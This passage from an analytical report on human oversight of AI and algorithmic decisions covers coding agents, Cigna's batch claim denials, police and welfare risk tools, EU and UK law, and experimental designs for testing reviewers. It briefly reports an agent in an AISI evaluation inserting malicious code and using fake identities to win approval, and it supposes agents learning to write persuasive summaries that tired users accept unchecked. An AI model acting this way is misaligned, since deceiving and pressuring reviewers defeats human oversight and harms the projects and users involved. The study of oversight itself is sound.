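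But the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of the agents' code quality. Users may also have learned to give agents better instructions. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments the most, which Yu and colleagues treat as a sign of less effort. Better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers have less to say about a change they want to approve.

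The time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This suggests a backlog, which would make attention part of the problem, although the figure doesn't measure reading time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a paper on AI-authored pull requests (2026), cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. So reviewers may be putting more work into AI code overall, even if some put in less as they get used to it.

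### A maintainer who refused

People do sometimes stop a harmful contribution. In July 2026, an agent took unsanctioned actions during a cybersecurity evaluation run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for approval. A human maintainer of the project recognised the problem and refused.

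Unlike Anthropic's testers, the maintainer was reviewing code for a real project, and the code came from a stranger rather than a tool the maintainer had chosen to use. These conditions favor independence, even though the agent was actively trying to undermine it. We can't estimate from a single refusal how often maintainers would catch such code, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A maintainer with three times as many contributions to review might be less vigilant.

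### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a good reviewer may get worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent's user has to keep track of its plan, its actions and their possible consequences while trying to get their own work done. Since the agent usually manages without help, the user gradually stops thinking through each step and approves out of habit. They also get less practice at the work itself, which makes them less able to recognise mistakes and gives them more reason to trust the agent. On this account, a shortage of attention can lead to a lack of independence and eventually a lack of ability.

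Training could make this worse, as with the hurried raters in the previous section. If developers treat approvals as signs of success, later versions of the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired users accept without checking.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its long-term claim is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues rely on older research on automation, developers' own accounts, and studies of people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays. This evidence concerns using AI more than overseeing it. The clinicians who became worse at finding tumours after working with AI are a closer match, but they weren't approving an agent's actions. The decline in Anthropic's study happened within a session, so it isn't evidence of lost skill. A direct test would follow developers for months and compare how well those who oversee agents and those who still write most of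 their own code find errors without AI.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives its user something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a plan that is hard to follow. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to settle into good habits. Their argument is stronger on how hard the task is than on whether people can adapt, because nobody has studied adaptation for long enough to judge.

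Another response is to give routine approvals to automated checks instead of people. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They recommend machine checks for properties that don't require judgment, and limits on what an agent may do without permission, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. Osmani similarly wants the amount of human review to depend on the damage a mistake could do. A minor settings change would get a quick automated check, while anything that handles payments would go to a responsible engineer.

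How much skill people would lose this way depends on what they were doing before. Someone who clicks "yes" 200 times a day without reading gets no useful practice, so automating those clicks would cause little loss of skill. But reviewers who read a colleague's code learn how the system works as well as finding defects. If automated review replaces that reading, the people who handle the remaining hard cases may understand the code less well than their predecessors did. This is Bainbridge's old problem of the operator who takes over only in an emergency. Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, which would take up some of the time that automated checks save.

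## Official, medical and insurance decisions: what records show and what laws require

When an insurer refuses a claim or the police decide how much protection a woman needs, the consequences fall on other people, whereas developers who approve a coding agent's commands usually bear the consequences themselves. Insurers and public offices rarely publish logs like those of software companies, so most evidence about their reviewers comes from journalists, auditors, courts and a few researchers.

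### Denials in batches

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, handled this step for some common tests. A program called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") compared each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the test necessary. Claims that didn't match went to a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds.

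Spending 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials takes 100 hours. Spending two minutes on each would take 10,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 30 doctors. Instead, three medical directors signed at least 264,000 denials between them.

Nobody can read and judge a claim in 1.2 seconds, so lack of time is a safer explanation here than it was for the coding agents' users. But former employees said the medical directors didn't see patients' records, so more time alone wouldn't have let them notice that a particular patient had a good reason for the test. Cigna also sent the directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which gave them a reason not to slow down.

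The shortage of time was also part of the design. Former executives said that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. In 2014, the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would deny over 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, probably less than the cost of an ordinary review, so hiring enough doctors to read every file would probably have wiped out the saving. *Flow-by-Flow* describes review becoming nominal when volume outgrows the reviewers, but at Cigna the volume of denials depended on nominal review from the start.

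### Cigna's reply and the patients' lawsuit

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple software that speeds up payments to doctors, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. It also said PxDx paid most claims automatically and the denials made up less than 1% of all its claims. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

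Cigna's description of the software matters because a simple matching rule may need less checking than an AI's judgment. If a policy covers a vitamin D test only for certain diagnoses and the bill lists none of them, a doctor may have little left to decide. In its filing, Cigna also quotes a sentence from ProPublica's article describing PxDx as merely a cheap way to find claims the company was entitled to refuse. But in the article, that sentence follows remarks by Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, and seems to summarise his view.

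The article also describes Cigna's refusal to pay for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Appeals can't show how common such mistakes were. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, or 15,000 out of 300,000. If 80% of those appeals succeeded, 12,000 denials, or 4% of the total, would be known errors, but the 285,000 denials that weren't appealed could all be right or all be wrong. The 80% figure comes from a different kind of case, in which patients had asked for approval before treatment. ProPublica later reported that, according to a congressional committee chair, about 80% of appealed denials of this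 kind in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned.

In 2023, patients sued Cigna in California. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its medical directors did. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. The judge held that the plan's wording plainly doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

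At that stage the judge had to treat the patients' main allegations, including the 1.2 seconds, as true, so the ruling isn't a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. He also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He accepted Cigna's evidence that the claims of three of the six patients hadn't gone through PxDx, which the patients called speculative without offering evidence of their own. By August 2026, the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) named only two plaintiffs. According to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026), the plaintiffs asked the court in October to approve a class of 3 million people.

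### When officials almost always agree

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer answers a questionnaire, and the program calculates a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. The officer can raise the level but not lower it. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases.

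Advisers in Poland's employment offices changed the algorithm's category even less often. Niklas reported in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019), an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that they questioned fewer than one in 100 of its decisions. He attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the algorithm was objective.

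These rates alone can't show whether the officials were passive. Let q be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, r the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. The override rate is then

o = q × r + (1 − q) × f

Very different processes can produce the same 5% override rate, and so the same 95% agreement.

| System's error rate (q) | Catch rate (r) | False rejection rate (f) | Agreement |
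|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 10% | 3.75% | 95% |

The first reviewer is perfect. The second rejects outputs at random, and the third misses nine-tenths of a poor system's mistakes.

If the algorithm's error rate (q) is known, the override rate (o) sets an upper limit of o/q on the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers correct. For example, if the Polish algorithm put 10% of people in the wrong category and advisers changed fewer than 1% of its decisions, they caught fewer than 10% of its mistakes.

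Errors in VioGén's ratings are hard even to define. Satariano and Toll Pifarré (2024) reported in *The New York Times* on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of whom it had rated at negligible or low risk. The system and the officers may have failed in some of these cases, but the low ratings alone don't prove it. If low-risk women are by far the largest group, many of the deaths will occur among them even when the ratings are accurate. For example, if 80% of women are at low risk and the other 20% are four times as likely to be killed, half of the deaths will be in the low-risk group.

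In both countries, the official also entered the answers into the system. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may let that belief guide the doubtful answers, so the calculated level already includes some of the officer's own judgment. In that case, an officer who agrees with the level is deferring less than a radiologist who agrees with an AI that has examined the image separately. An official can also change the result by changing an answer, which leaves no override in the log.

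### Mental-health auditors before and after AI

Records that cover the same reviewers with and without AI are more informative. McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health*, studied ten licensed therapists who work as auditors at Headway, a US network of mental-health providers. The auditors check the notes that clinicians write after a patient's first appointment and pass or fail each note on 13 items, such as whether it covers the patient's history of trauma or contains an evidence-based treatment plan. Headway retrains and reassesses clinicians who don't meet its standards.

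From April to July 2025, the auditors worked without AI. In August and September, they also saw a verdict and a short reason from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 before making their own decision on each item.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes reviewed | 9,711 in four months | 2,677 in two months |
| Notes per month (calculated) | about 2,430 | about 1,340 |
| Mean time per note | 8.77 minutes | 8.06 minutes |

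The overall pass rate rose by about 2%, but some items changed much more. Auditors passed far fewer treatment plans than before, and they agreed with the AI's verdict on that item almost every time. They passed more notes on trauma, self-harm and harm to others, again with high agreement. Pass rates hardly changed where an auditor agreed with the AI on an item less than 90% of the time, but some rose or fell sharply where agreement was higher. The changes ranged from −35% to +35%. The paper describes this as a range across auditors, but it also reports that no single auditor stood out, so the range probably covers each auditor's change on each item.

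A heavier workload doesn't explain these changes. The auditors spent only 8% less time on each note, and the number of notes per month fell by about 45%. So the study is some evidence that AI can influence professional reviewers who aren't under growing pressure.

The time spent on the note itself may have fallen by more than the average shows, however, because the later reviews included reading the AI's 13 verdicts and reasons. If that reading took two minutes, the time left for the note fell from 8.77 minutes to 6.06. The time saving is also less certain than its p-value of 0.002 suggests, because the statistical test treated thousands of reviews as independent when only ten people did them. If the slower auditors did a smaller share of the reviews after August, the average would have fallen without anyone working faster.

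No control group of auditors continued without AI, so other changes in August could have affected the scores. A general improvement in clinicians' notes would not easily explain why auditors became stricter about treatment plans and more lenient about trauma, but a change in the instructions could. For example, if Headway clarified how to score treatment plans while writing the AI's prompts, auditors might have become stricter and agreed with the AI more often without being swayed by it.

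The paper mentions an increase in agreement with the AI but gives no agreement rate for the earlier period, when there were no AI verdicts. Running the same model on the older notes would provide that rate. Agreement of 97% afterwards would be weak evidence of deference if auditors had already agreed with the AI on 95% of treatment plans, but the AI's influence would be much more plausible if they had agreed on only 70%.

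Even proof that the AI influenced the auditors wouldn't show that it made their judgments worse. Clinicians may mention trauma in several parts of a note, and McLeod and colleagues suggest that the AI may have found passages the auditors would have missed. It may also have accepted a passing mention that a careful auditor would have rejected. Nobody rescored the notes independently, so the study can't distinguish between these possibilities. At least one author is affiliated with Headway, but McLeod and colleagues state these limits clearly and recommend a randomised trial in which some auditors see the AI's verdict later or not at all.

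### Officials who went their own way

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A program gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records about the family. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

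The fault tested staff as deliberately seeded errors would, but nobody had planned it, so they weren't on their best behaviour. Like the intensive-care physicians who had already examined the patient, they had other information to compare with the machine's output, which may be why they did well. They had the caller's allegations, which the program didn't use, and could look up the family's records themselves.

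Staff can override wrong scores more often than right ones without catching most of the wrong ones. A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the program should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger, and the fault can't show how often staff noticed when it was.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk tool's assessment when setting bail and encouraged them to release people at low or moderate risk without requiring money. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson analysed more than a million criminal cases and found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

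This counts against the idea that officials inevitably come to trust a system as they get used to it, but it doesn't show that the judges were correcting the tool's mistakes. Stevenson found that the increase in releases came with more missed court dates and more crime before trial, so some judges may have had good reason to become cautious again. Others may have preferred their own habits. Judges who act independently of the tool can also add errors of their own. In another study of Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation of release without money bail more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

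### What the rules treat as the problem

Laws on human review specify what a reviewer must have, and these requirements reflect lawmakers' views of why review fails. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly addresses independence and ability. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

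Neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case, though a court could decide that nobody can oversee a system effectively in 1.2 seconds, or that "support" includes enough colleagues to share the work. The requirement about awareness is also weaker than it looks, because training about automation bias helped little in the flight-simulation experiments.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act goes further and requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. A second reviewer helps most when they don't know what the first decided. Legislators may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although mistakes in those areas can be especially serious.

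The main duties for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. There is therefore no record yet of how reviewers behave under these duties.

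Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having a person confirm each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA calculated a score for her, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

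Under this test, it doesn't matter why a loan officer relies on the score. Officers may draw strongly on it because they are hurried, trust it or have no other information, but a careful officer may also do so because it is accurate. The test is a reasonable way to decide whether an applicant deserves legal protection, but a lender can't use it to work out how to improve its review.

Under UK law, a decision now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The ICO's guidance covers all three limits, because it includes reviewers' caseload, competence, authority and independence. The ICO warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

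American rules are less uniform. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that states including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building rules for government AI that include human review, and warns that policymakers may mistake a person's presence for judgment. California's law for health insurers allows only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues to deny care as medically unnecessary. This law doesn't mention time either, but the judge in the Cigna case in effect treated having enough time to judge as part of a doctor's decision, reasoning that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

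| Rule | Attention | Independence | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "Support", but no limit on caseload | Awareness of automation bias; power to override | Competence, training, understanding of the system |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | Not mentioned | Heavy reliance on a score can make the score the decision | Not mentioned |
| ICO guidance | Caseload | Authority and independence | Competence |
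| California's health insurance rule | Not mentioned, but relevant to the judge in the Cigna case | A professional must make the decision | Licence and clinical competence |

### Whether requiring review makes matters worse

Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they can do harm. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. The policies then give false reassurance, because an agency can justify a tool that is too unreliable or controversial to use alone by promising that an official will check it. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and the official catches 10% of its mistakes, the agency can describe the tool as supervised even though 9% of cases are still decided wrongly.

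He would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine both the justification and the evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers instead of the person operating it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. An insurer's doctor whose name is on 121,000 denial letters could be blamed in the same way, as could a Polish adviser whose manager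 discouraged overrides.

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had their own information, show that people can sometimes review an algorithm's output usefully. This refutes only the strongest version of Green's argument. He can still object to a law that assumes, without testing, that every official can do the same.

A duty to have a person decide gives people something to enforce. The patients suing Cigna lost their claim for benefits because they couldn't point to plan terms that entitled them to payment, but their claim that no doctor had really made the decision survived. The doctors' signatures may have made PxDx, Cigna's claim-review system, look legitimate for years, but the patients are using the requirement behind those signatures to challenge it.

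The effect of removing a review requirement also depends on what the agency would do without it. Green is right that the requirement does harm if it keeps in use a bad algorithm that the agency would otherwise abandon. But if the agency would otherwise run the algorithm with no review, even a reviewer who catches 10% of its mistakes may be worth having, provided they don't reject too many correct outputs. Poland's experience supports Green's argument. Advisers there rarely changed the algorithm's decisions, and the government dropped the system in 2019 after criticism from the state audit office and a constitutional court ruling.

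Elish's argument is harder to reconcile with the evidence that accountability makes people check more carefully, because relieving reviewers of all blame might make them less vigilant. But the students in the flight simulator had some control over the errors they had to answer for, since they could read the other instruments and act on them. A medical director who can't see the patient's file has no such control, and holding that doctor responsible would do little to prevent further mistakes.

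## Designing a review process and testing which limit binds

An organisation has to know which limit binds before it can choose a remedy. Cigna's medical directors signed denials in batches and couldn't see patients' records, so neither ten minutes per claim nor access to the records would have helped much on its own. The organisation, not its reviewers, usually chooses the remedy. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) points out that the organisations that deploy AI determine whether people have the time, authority and resources to act on what they find.

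### Spending attention where it matters

When attention is the limit, reviewers need fewer cases. An organisation can choose which cases to keep by asking how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could be undone. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations a day at a benefits office whose reviewers have 50 hours a day between them, or three minutes per case. 100 of the recommendations would stop someone's payments and 900 would continue them. The office can recover an overpayment later, but someone whose payments stop may lose their home in the meantime. Reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each of the 100 stoppages, which takes about 33 hours, and another 15 hours checking a random 60 of the other 900, at 15 minutes each.

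The random checks matter because a fixed rule is easy to exploit. *Queue & AI* (2026), a paper on how AI affects workflows, warns that once attackers learn which cases get little review, they can concentrate just below the threshold. Random checks make that riskier and also show whether the rule sorts cases well.

Smaller units of work can help too. A developer can read a 60-line change in one sitting and reject it without holding up everything else, but is more likely to skim a 600-line change. Units can also be too small. Each of Claude Code's permission prompts concerns a single action, and testers still approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted among them. A sensible unit is the smallest piece of work whose consequences the reviewer can judge. When an agent is moving a database, that may be the whole sequence of commands.

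Organisations can also cap caseloads or session length, as EU rules do for airport X-ray screeners. However, the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time.

A cap works only if the excess cases wait. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety company Apollo Research, considers an incident in which automated monitors flag 5,000 actions by a company's AI agents. At about 50 transcripts a week, the pace Anthropic has reported for its human reviewers, reviewing them would take almost two years. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, but the company would probably also have to pause the agents.

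### What a random sample can establish

If people can correct errors afterwards, an organisation may not need to review every output. When checkers find no errors in n randomly chosen outputs, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. For 300 outputs, that limit is 1%, because if 1% of all outputs were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). At five minutes each, 300 checks take 25 hours, compared with 833 hours to review all 10,000 daily outputs in the earlier example.

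This calculation assumes that the checkers notice every error in the sample. If they notice only half, the true error rate could be about 2% even when they find none. If they notice only 15%, it could be nearly 7%. Hurried or deferential checkers therefore make the error rate look lower than it is, so it is worth giving them plenty of time and hiding the AI's answer until they have reached their own.

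At 10,000 outputs a day, even a 1% error rate would mean 100 wrong outputs daily. A sample of 300 can easily miss a kind of error that occurs once in 5,000 cases. Missing it is acceptable if the error is a misfiled letter, but not if it is a command that deletes customer data.

### Keeping human and AI judgments apart

When reviewers have time but follow the AI anyway, the obvious design is to have them give their own answer before seeing the AI's, though this had mixed results in trials. An organisation can strengthen this process by keeping both answers and sending disagreements to someone else.

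A Glasgow project keeps human and AI judgments apart by having people and an AI produce separate appraisals of research evidence. An earlier study, *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, compared language models' appraisals with a human consensus and looked for tasks where combining people and AI would work better than the traditional procedure.

When a person and an AI judge items separately, the answers they agree on still need some checking. Suppose the person is right on 85% of yes-or-no items and the AI on 80%. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 71% of items, and about 4% of the agreed answers are wrong. If they share more mistakes, so that both are wrong on 10% of items, they agree on 85%, and nearly 12% of the agreed answers are wrong. Fewer disagreements can therefore mean more shared mistakes. A second person should check all the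 disputed answers and a random sample of the agreed ones.

This arrangement also gives the organisation a continuous record of what people conclude without AI, which it can use to calculate Ghanem's ratio of miss rates. But someone has to assess every item from scratch. An organisation with a backlog could do this for a random tenth of its cases and still learn how often its reviewers would have disagreed with the AI.

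Hiding the AI's answer doesn't help if a manager wants approvals. Reviewers then need pay and reporting lines separate from the team that benefits, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat had under the new system. Second reviewers shouldn't see earlier approvals, and their queue should mix approved cases with new ones so they can't infer that a colleague has already passed everything in it.

### Equipping reviewers to see and stop errors

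An organisation can check for an ability limit fairly easily by giving reviewers past cases the AI got wrong, without its answers or a deadline, and asking them to judge each one. Anthropic's study of planted commands had no such check.

If reviewers fail this check, they may need more information, or the case may need a different reviewer. Faas and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. A hospital might need a cardiologist to judge a diagnosis and an oversight expert to notice that the AI has started failing on images from a new scanner. Tools can help both, preferably by supplying evidence, such as a source passage or a test result, and leaving the verdict to the person.

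Reviewers also need a way to act on what they see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for oversight, separates monitoring from intervention and says intervention requires opportunity, capability and resources. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed and Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another 2.5 hours, so a faster way to stop it might have helped more than a better reviewer.

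### A test with five groups

An organisation that doesn't know which limit binds can vary both review time and the order of judgment in one experiment (a factorial design).

1. Collect real errors that the AI has made, and similar outputs that were correct. If there are too few errors, make more by altering correct outputs.
2. Divide reviewers at random into five groups. Four groups review the AI's outputs, with either normal or doubled time per case, and with the AI's answer either shown first or hidden until they have recorded their own. The fifth group judges the same cases with doubled time and no AI.
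3. Double the time by halving the caseload, not by setting a timer. Give the judgment-first groups the same total time as the groups that see the AI's answer first.
4. Seed the errors into ordinary work, with the AI's usual explanation and confidence, and make sure that none of them can take effect.
5. Continue for several weeks, because people who are used to hurrying may not slow down immediately. Record the false rejection rate as well as the catch rate.

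The table shows invented catch rates for different limits.

| What limits the reviewers | AI first, normal time | AI first, doubled time | Judgment first, normal time | Judgment first, doubled time | No AI, doubled time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Independence | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ability | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Attention and independence, acting separately | 15% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
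| Deference that lessens with time | 30% | 55% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Deference that wastes extra time | 15% | 15% | 30% | 60% | 60% |

Real results will be messier. Answering first takes work, so the judgment-first group with normal time may run out of time and do worse than the table suggests. The organisation also has to score the group without AI differently, by whether people reach the right answer, and on yes-or-no questions half of their guesses will be right.

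### What an interaction means

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the row where attention and independence act separately, extra time raises the catch rate by 15 percentage points when the AI's answer comes first and by 30 when the reviewer's answer comes first. This is an interaction when measured in percentage points but not as a ratio, since extra time doubles the catch rate in both cases. The formula catch rate = e × s × i predicts this pattern when time changes only e, the share of cases examined, and the order of judgment changes only i, the independence factor.

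The interaction is more informative when the ratios also differ. If extra time mainly helps people who see the AI's answer first, it is probably making them defer less. Results from the alien puzzles weakly suggest this, since the clocks made more difference when the AI's answer came first. An organisation with this pattern could give reviewers more time or adopt a new procedure, but would gain little more from doing both.

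If extra time mainly helps reviewers who give their own answer before seeing the AI's, the others may be using it to confirm what the AI told them, as participants in Recchia's second experiment seem to have done. Hiring more reviewers would then waste money unless the organisation also had them answer before seeing the AI's output.

The row for ability needs the most caution, because reviewers who want to please a manager could produce the same flat result. They can write down the convenient answer before seeing the AI's, or without any AI. To rule this out, the organisation would need equally skilled outsiders to judge the cases. If the outsiders catch 60% and its own staff catch 30% in every group, the staff probably don't lack ability.

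*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) shows how to read an interaction in real data. The researchers varied whether people had AI advice and how high the stakes were. Advice lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points. The estimated interaction with stakes was 1.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so higher stakes could plausibly have reduced the loss by up to about seven points or increased it by up to about four, but they almost certainly didn't remove most of it. With a standard error of ten points, the same estimate would have been compatible with higher stakes removing the whole loss, and the researchers would have learned very little from finding no significant interaction.

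Two amounts of review time may also be too few to show whether the catch rate levels off. If the rate keeps rising until everything has been checked, as it did for the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages*, that suggests attention is the only limit. If it levels off well below 100%, more time won't be enough.

### How many seeded errors the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

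n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

seeded errors. Detecting a rise from 15% to 30% takes about 118 per group. If 2% of cases are seeded, each group has to review 5,900 cases, and five groups need 29,500. Detecting that extra time adds 30 points in one condition and only 15 in the other, as in the row with two separate limits, takes about 275 seeded errors per group.

These numbers are correct only if the results for different seeded errors are independent. Reviewers differ, so showing 20 errors to one person gives less information about reviewers in general than showing one error to each of 20 people. If each reviewer sees m seeded errors, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer, the organisation has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, it needs about 342 seeded errors instead of 118, and about 17,100 cases instead of 5,900.

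Anthropic avoided this problem by showing each tester a single dangerous command. A small office can't do that, but it could compare two groups instead of five and collect results for several months. It could also have each reviewer work under every condition. This would remove much of the effect of differences between reviewers, although a hurried pace may carry over from one condition to the next.

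### Seeing errors and being willing to reject

Suppose one group catches 30% of seeded errors and rejects 2% of correct outputs, while another catches 60% and rejects 10%. The second group may be better at spotting errors, or it may just reject more of everything. Signal detection theory, the psychology method behind the d′ measure used earlier, distinguishes between these possibilities.

In this theory, each output looks more or less wrong to the reviewer. Wrong outputs usually look worse than correct ones, but the two kinds overlap, so the reviewer has to draw a line and reject whatever falls beyond it. Sensitivity (d′) measures how far apart the two kinds are on average. The criterion (c) measures where the reviewer draws the line, and a higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before rejecting an output.

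The formula for c uses the same function z as the one for d′:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 30% | 60% |
| False rejection rate | 2% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.29 | 0.51 |

Both groups are equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, and B is just more willing to reject. If A's catch rate is too low, it might be enough to make rejection easier, for example by no longer requiring an explanation for every rejection. A would then also reject more correct outputs.

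Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to study how well people oversee AI. They argue that the theory can also cover unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs the reviewer should have rejected.

The best place to draw the line depends on how often the AI is wrong and what each kind of mistake costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. If a share q of outputs is wrong, a reviewer should reject an output when the impression it gives is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

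β = [(1 − q) / q] × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed error)

Suppose a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false rejection. If 5% of outputs are wrong, an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 1.53 catches about 79% of errors and rejects about 23% of correct outputs, so both A and B are too reluctant to reject. If only 0.5% of outputs are wrong, the ideal reviewer catches about 23% of errors and rejects about 1% of correct outputs. A reviewer's catch rate can therefore fall as the right response to a better AI, although this may look like complacency.

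Seeing the AI's answer can also justify a change in the reviewer's decision threshold. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the ideal human uses a different threshold depending on the system's output. An organisation that finds such a shift still has to work out whether it is larger than the AI's accuracy warrants.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both quantities in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, and some of them had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its recommendations didn't significantly change their accuracy or sensitivity, but they lowered the amount of evidence people needed to say the theme was present, by 0.19 on the criterion scale, or 0.34 when the AI also gave explanations. People who knew more about the task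 had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no more stable.

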